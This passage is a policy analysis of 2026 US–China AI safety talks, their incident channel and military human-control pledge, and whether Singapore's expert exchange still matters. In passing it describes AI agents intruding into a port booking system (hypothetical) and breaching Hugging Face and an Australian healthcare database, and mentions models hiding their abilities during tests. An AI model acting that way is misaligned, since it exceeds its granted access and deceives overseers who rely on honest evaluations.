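Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September agreement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who each side's contact would be.

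Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent gets into a Chinese port's booking system, copies some files and leaves. The laboratory may consider this a test that went wrong, and the US Treasury may decide that it doesn't threaten national security. Under a narrow definition of what warrants a call, nobody would call Beijing. If the port then found the intrusion, Chinese officials would have to guess whether it was an attack, which the channel is supposed to prevent. A broad definition would avoid this, but it would lead to many more calls, including some about faults that companies would rather keep quiet.

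Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November round to deal with these details. Its post, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), proposed that the two sides agree on:

- how to grade AI risks, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information
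- what happens if one side doesn't report

The last of these is ambitious, since it would turn a telephone line into an obligation.

It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Bessent described it in a speech on 10 November but did not say whether it was operational, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Neither government appears to have named the offices that would answer a call. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say the two governments need "a habit of talking" first. That seems right, because China has left an existing military line unanswered before.

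### Shenzhen and Miami

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government had come to announcing technical work.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a pledge to cooperate more on AI.

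The next day, Bessent was more specific, saying that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the pledge appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

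Bessent also described the pledge in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing its own route, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an attack. Joe Biden and Xi's agreement of November 2024 was narrower but clearer, because it concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump announced that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails at all. He still opposed multilateral rules, however, and rejected global regulation at the APEC summit while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety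 cooperation* (2026).

The next working round was due on 27 November, according to UDN. Trump and Xi also plan to meet at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), at a Trump family resort near Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, and neither side has announced an AI agreement for the meeting.

*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing sources, that American officials had cut back the G20's agenda by July and saw the summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. On this subject, the leaders of the other large economies may have little to do in Miami except wait for the outcome of the Trump–Xi meeting.

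### The marginality argument

That is roughly the position in which the marginality argument places Singapore. The argument goes:

1. Two governments and a few companies make the decisions that determine how dangerous AI becomes.
2. The two governments can now talk to each other directly.
3. Meetings of experts bind nobody.
4. So a meeting in a third country changes very little.

Several writers have defended parts of this argument. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the United States and China were the only AI superpowers and should begin by talking to each other. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren want the two governments to run an incident dialogue themselves. Alex Capri advises middle powers to build their own expertise and deal directly with technology companies, which suggests that he sees limited value in hosting. None of them says that Singapore's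 meetings are worthless, so the full argument above is stronger than anything they have written.

The claim about who decides is mostly true. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and no meeting in Singapore can change an export rule or stop a training run. Other governments have some influence, because the EU regulates models sold there and many countries host data centres. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries, so Washington evidently thinks those data centres matter.

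But the inclusion of companies weakens the argument. If a few companies make many of the important decisions, a meeting that their researchers attend can't be marginal just because it takes place in a third country. Those researchers can often make the changes to model testing that a Treasury secretary could ask their laboratory to make. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance all had people at the 2026 exchange, and there is no sign that they have seats in the official dialogue.

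The claim about direct talks has become much stronger since September. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the new chip restrictions and during a scandal over the former Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, events that might have ended a weaker dialogue. But so far the two governments have mostly agreed to talk further, and their incident channel may not be working yet.

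Experts bind nobody, but the official dialogue has not bound anyone either. The military pledge, for example, is something Bessent described on television. An official promise still matters more than a professor's signature, because presidents can order their armed forces to comply.

Even if all three claims were completely true, the conclusion would not follow, because experts with no power to bind anyone can still work out a method that officials later adopt, as scientists often have in arms control. Whether the ISE has done this is an empirical question.

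### Shared topics and missing links

The dialogue's announced topics look very much like parts of the Singapore Consensus:

| Subject | Official dialogue | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Exchange best practices for testing models before release | Develop better tests, including tests that work when a model can detect them |
| Incidents | Set up a direct channel for warnings | Share reports of serious incidents |
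| Human oversight | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Develop off-switches, overrides and ways to supervise AI agents |

Both governments had good reasons to choose these subjects regardless of Singapore, so the overlap is weak evidence of its influence. CAISI was already testing models before their release, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July had shown why incident warnings matter, and the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons had covered human control. The overlap on human oversight is also partly a matter of wording, since Bessent was talking about military command, whereas the Consensus is mostly about whether people can supervise and stop an AI system.

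The overlap is only weak evidence that the Consensus influenced the dialogue's agenda, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose you initially put the chance of influence at 10%, and that these three subjects were certain to be on the agenda with that influence and 95% likely to be there without it. Seeing them on the agenda should then raise your estimate to 10 / (10 + 0.95 × 90), or about 10.5%.

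An unusual detail would be much better evidence. Suppose the two governments adopted an odd definition of "incident" that first appeared in the Consensus. If this was 50% likely with the Consensus's influence and 1% likely without it, the probability of influence would rise from 10% to about 85%. Neither government has published a definition, so nobody can check for a match yet.

People who took part in both the ISEs and the September talks would also link the two. None of the three officials who led the talks contributed to either ISE, and the governments have not published lists of their technical advisers. The most plausible go-between is Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who has helped steer both ISEs and has chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. He could have passed on ideas from Singapore, but there is no public sign that he did.

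Unofficial experts have had some contact with people close to the talks. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to leading participants in a US–China track 2 dialogue, and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, before publishing its suggestions for November. It did not name the dialogue, and the suggestions may have originated with the Chinese officials. Neither Bessent nor the Chinese foreign ministry is reported to have mentioned the Singapore Consensus when describing the talks.

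### What the two leaders leave out

The best reply to the argument that third-country venues are marginal is that the official US–China dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office. The trade truce needs another extension by 10 January, and the new Congress is likely to press for tighter chip controls.

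Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the midterm elections would not fundamentally change Beijing's approach, because the White House would still matter most. This suggests that the direct dialogue is more secure for the next two years than after that. The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump replaced Biden, and officials effectively had to start again. By contrast, all eight members of the ISE's first planning committee returned for the second exchange.

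The dialogue also leaves out every other country. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database in June, a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. In November Australia and China agreed to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* ("Mainland China and Australia to build an AI dialogue mechanism"). A bilateral dialogue works for Australia, but it is an inefficient way to spread technical knowledge. The 13 countries at the 2026 ISE would need 78 separate dialogues for each to talk to all the others, while a single meeting in Singapore can provide some of the same exchange.

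Washington may see the absence of other countries as an advantage because it keeps the talks away from global governance. Yuyuan Tantian, by contrast, wanted more countries to have a voice. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether to use a third-country process even if both found its technical work useful.

Technical preparation is a more practical need. Suppose American officials tell their Chinese counterparts that a new model passed its cyberattack test, and the Chinese officials say the same about one of theirs. To learn anything from these results, each side needs to know the tasks, how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and what counted as a pass. Even the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, which cooperate closely, once got very different scores for the same agent. American and Chinese testers would probably differ by more, and would have more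 reason to suspect each other of cheating.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Governments can't usefully agree to require a test until they agree on how to run it.

This shows that the dialogue needs engineers, but not that they have to meet in Singapore. Bessent could bring people from CAISI to the official talks, and China could bring its own testers. Those talks also move faster than an annual meeting, with rounds planned in September and November and a leaders' summit in December. Singapore's advantage is that engineers can compare methods there before either government has decided what it is willing to discuss. That matters most for subjects on which officials are not ready to commit, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

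### Visas and exit bans

Travel restrictions make a third-country venue more useful. A 2020 US presidential proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington links to China's military. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the visitors might reveal secrets or be detained. Americans also worry about visiting China, since the State Department has warned that Chinese authorities sometimes stop foreigners from leaving.

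Scientific conferences have the same problem. In 2025 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some researchers had trouble getting US visas.

Chinese and American citizens can both make short visits to Singapore without a visa, so an engineer from Alibaba and one from Anthropic can usually get there at a few days' notice. But Malaysia also admits both without a visa, which makes Kuala Lumpur an equally easy place to meet.

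A third-country venue can solve entry problems, but it can't help people whose government or employer won't let them leave. Beijing can stop an AI researcher from travelling to any country. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly turned down an invitation to the 2025 Paris summit, although France would surely have given him a visa. China has also reportedly restricted the movement of people at AI companies with operations in Singapore. American companies can keep their staff at home too, for security or legal reasons.

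The travel argument is therefore strongest when tense relations make it hard for experts to visit the rival country but both governments still want them to talk. Relations were roughly like this in November 2026, despite the warm tone in Shenzhen.

### Other meetings that could replace Singapore

Several unofficial groups already bring Americans and Chinese together to discuss AI. They differ a good deal in who attends, which affects how well they could replace the ISE.

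| Meeting | Main participants | Closest to Singapore's work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists | Loss of control and safety research | Fewer company engineers |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Security scholars and former officials | Human control of weapons | Little work on building and testing models |
| Thailand group | Former officials and military experts | Investigating accidents | Focus on military uses |

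The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest substitute. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in Britain in 2023, and all four have since helped steer the ISE. Their group has also gone further than the Consensus, which leaves decisions about red lines to policymakers. In Beijing in March 2024, the group's members proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

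These scientists would almost certainly keep talking if Singapore stopped hosting. They already know each other, and they met in Shanghai in July 2025, three months after the first ISE. The ISE therefore adds little for Bengio and Yao.

The case is different for company engineers. A small group of eminent scientists can agree on a red line, but engineers at companies such as Alibaba or Google DeepMind have to build the test that detects when a model is about to cross it. The ISE already brings such engineers together. The Dialogues could invite more of them, but a larger group would find it harder to agree on statements as specific as the Beijing red lines.

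The security dialogues are better placed to influence the official talks. Their participants include former officials with contacts in Washington and Beijing, and human control of weapons is already on the leaders' agenda. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Brookings was also hosting discussions in October 2026 about practical ways forward for the AI dialogue. If Bessent's staff want outside advice on the military pledge, they have little reason to seek it from Singapore.

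American states offer another route. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust and institutions with China while the federal government moved more slowly. Many leading American AI labs are in California, so the state has some power over them that Singapore lacks. But a state can't make foreign policy, and Washington could object to a separate arrangement with Beijing much more easily than to a scientific meeting abroad.

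Another city could copy the ISE's format within a year or two. It would need money, an organiser that both sides accept, and enough well-known scientists to persuade the companies to come. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, which supported the 2026 exchange, could take much of their experience elsewhere. Singapore would be harder to replace if the same engineers returned each year and worked on joint tests between meetings, because a new host could not easily recreate those relationships.
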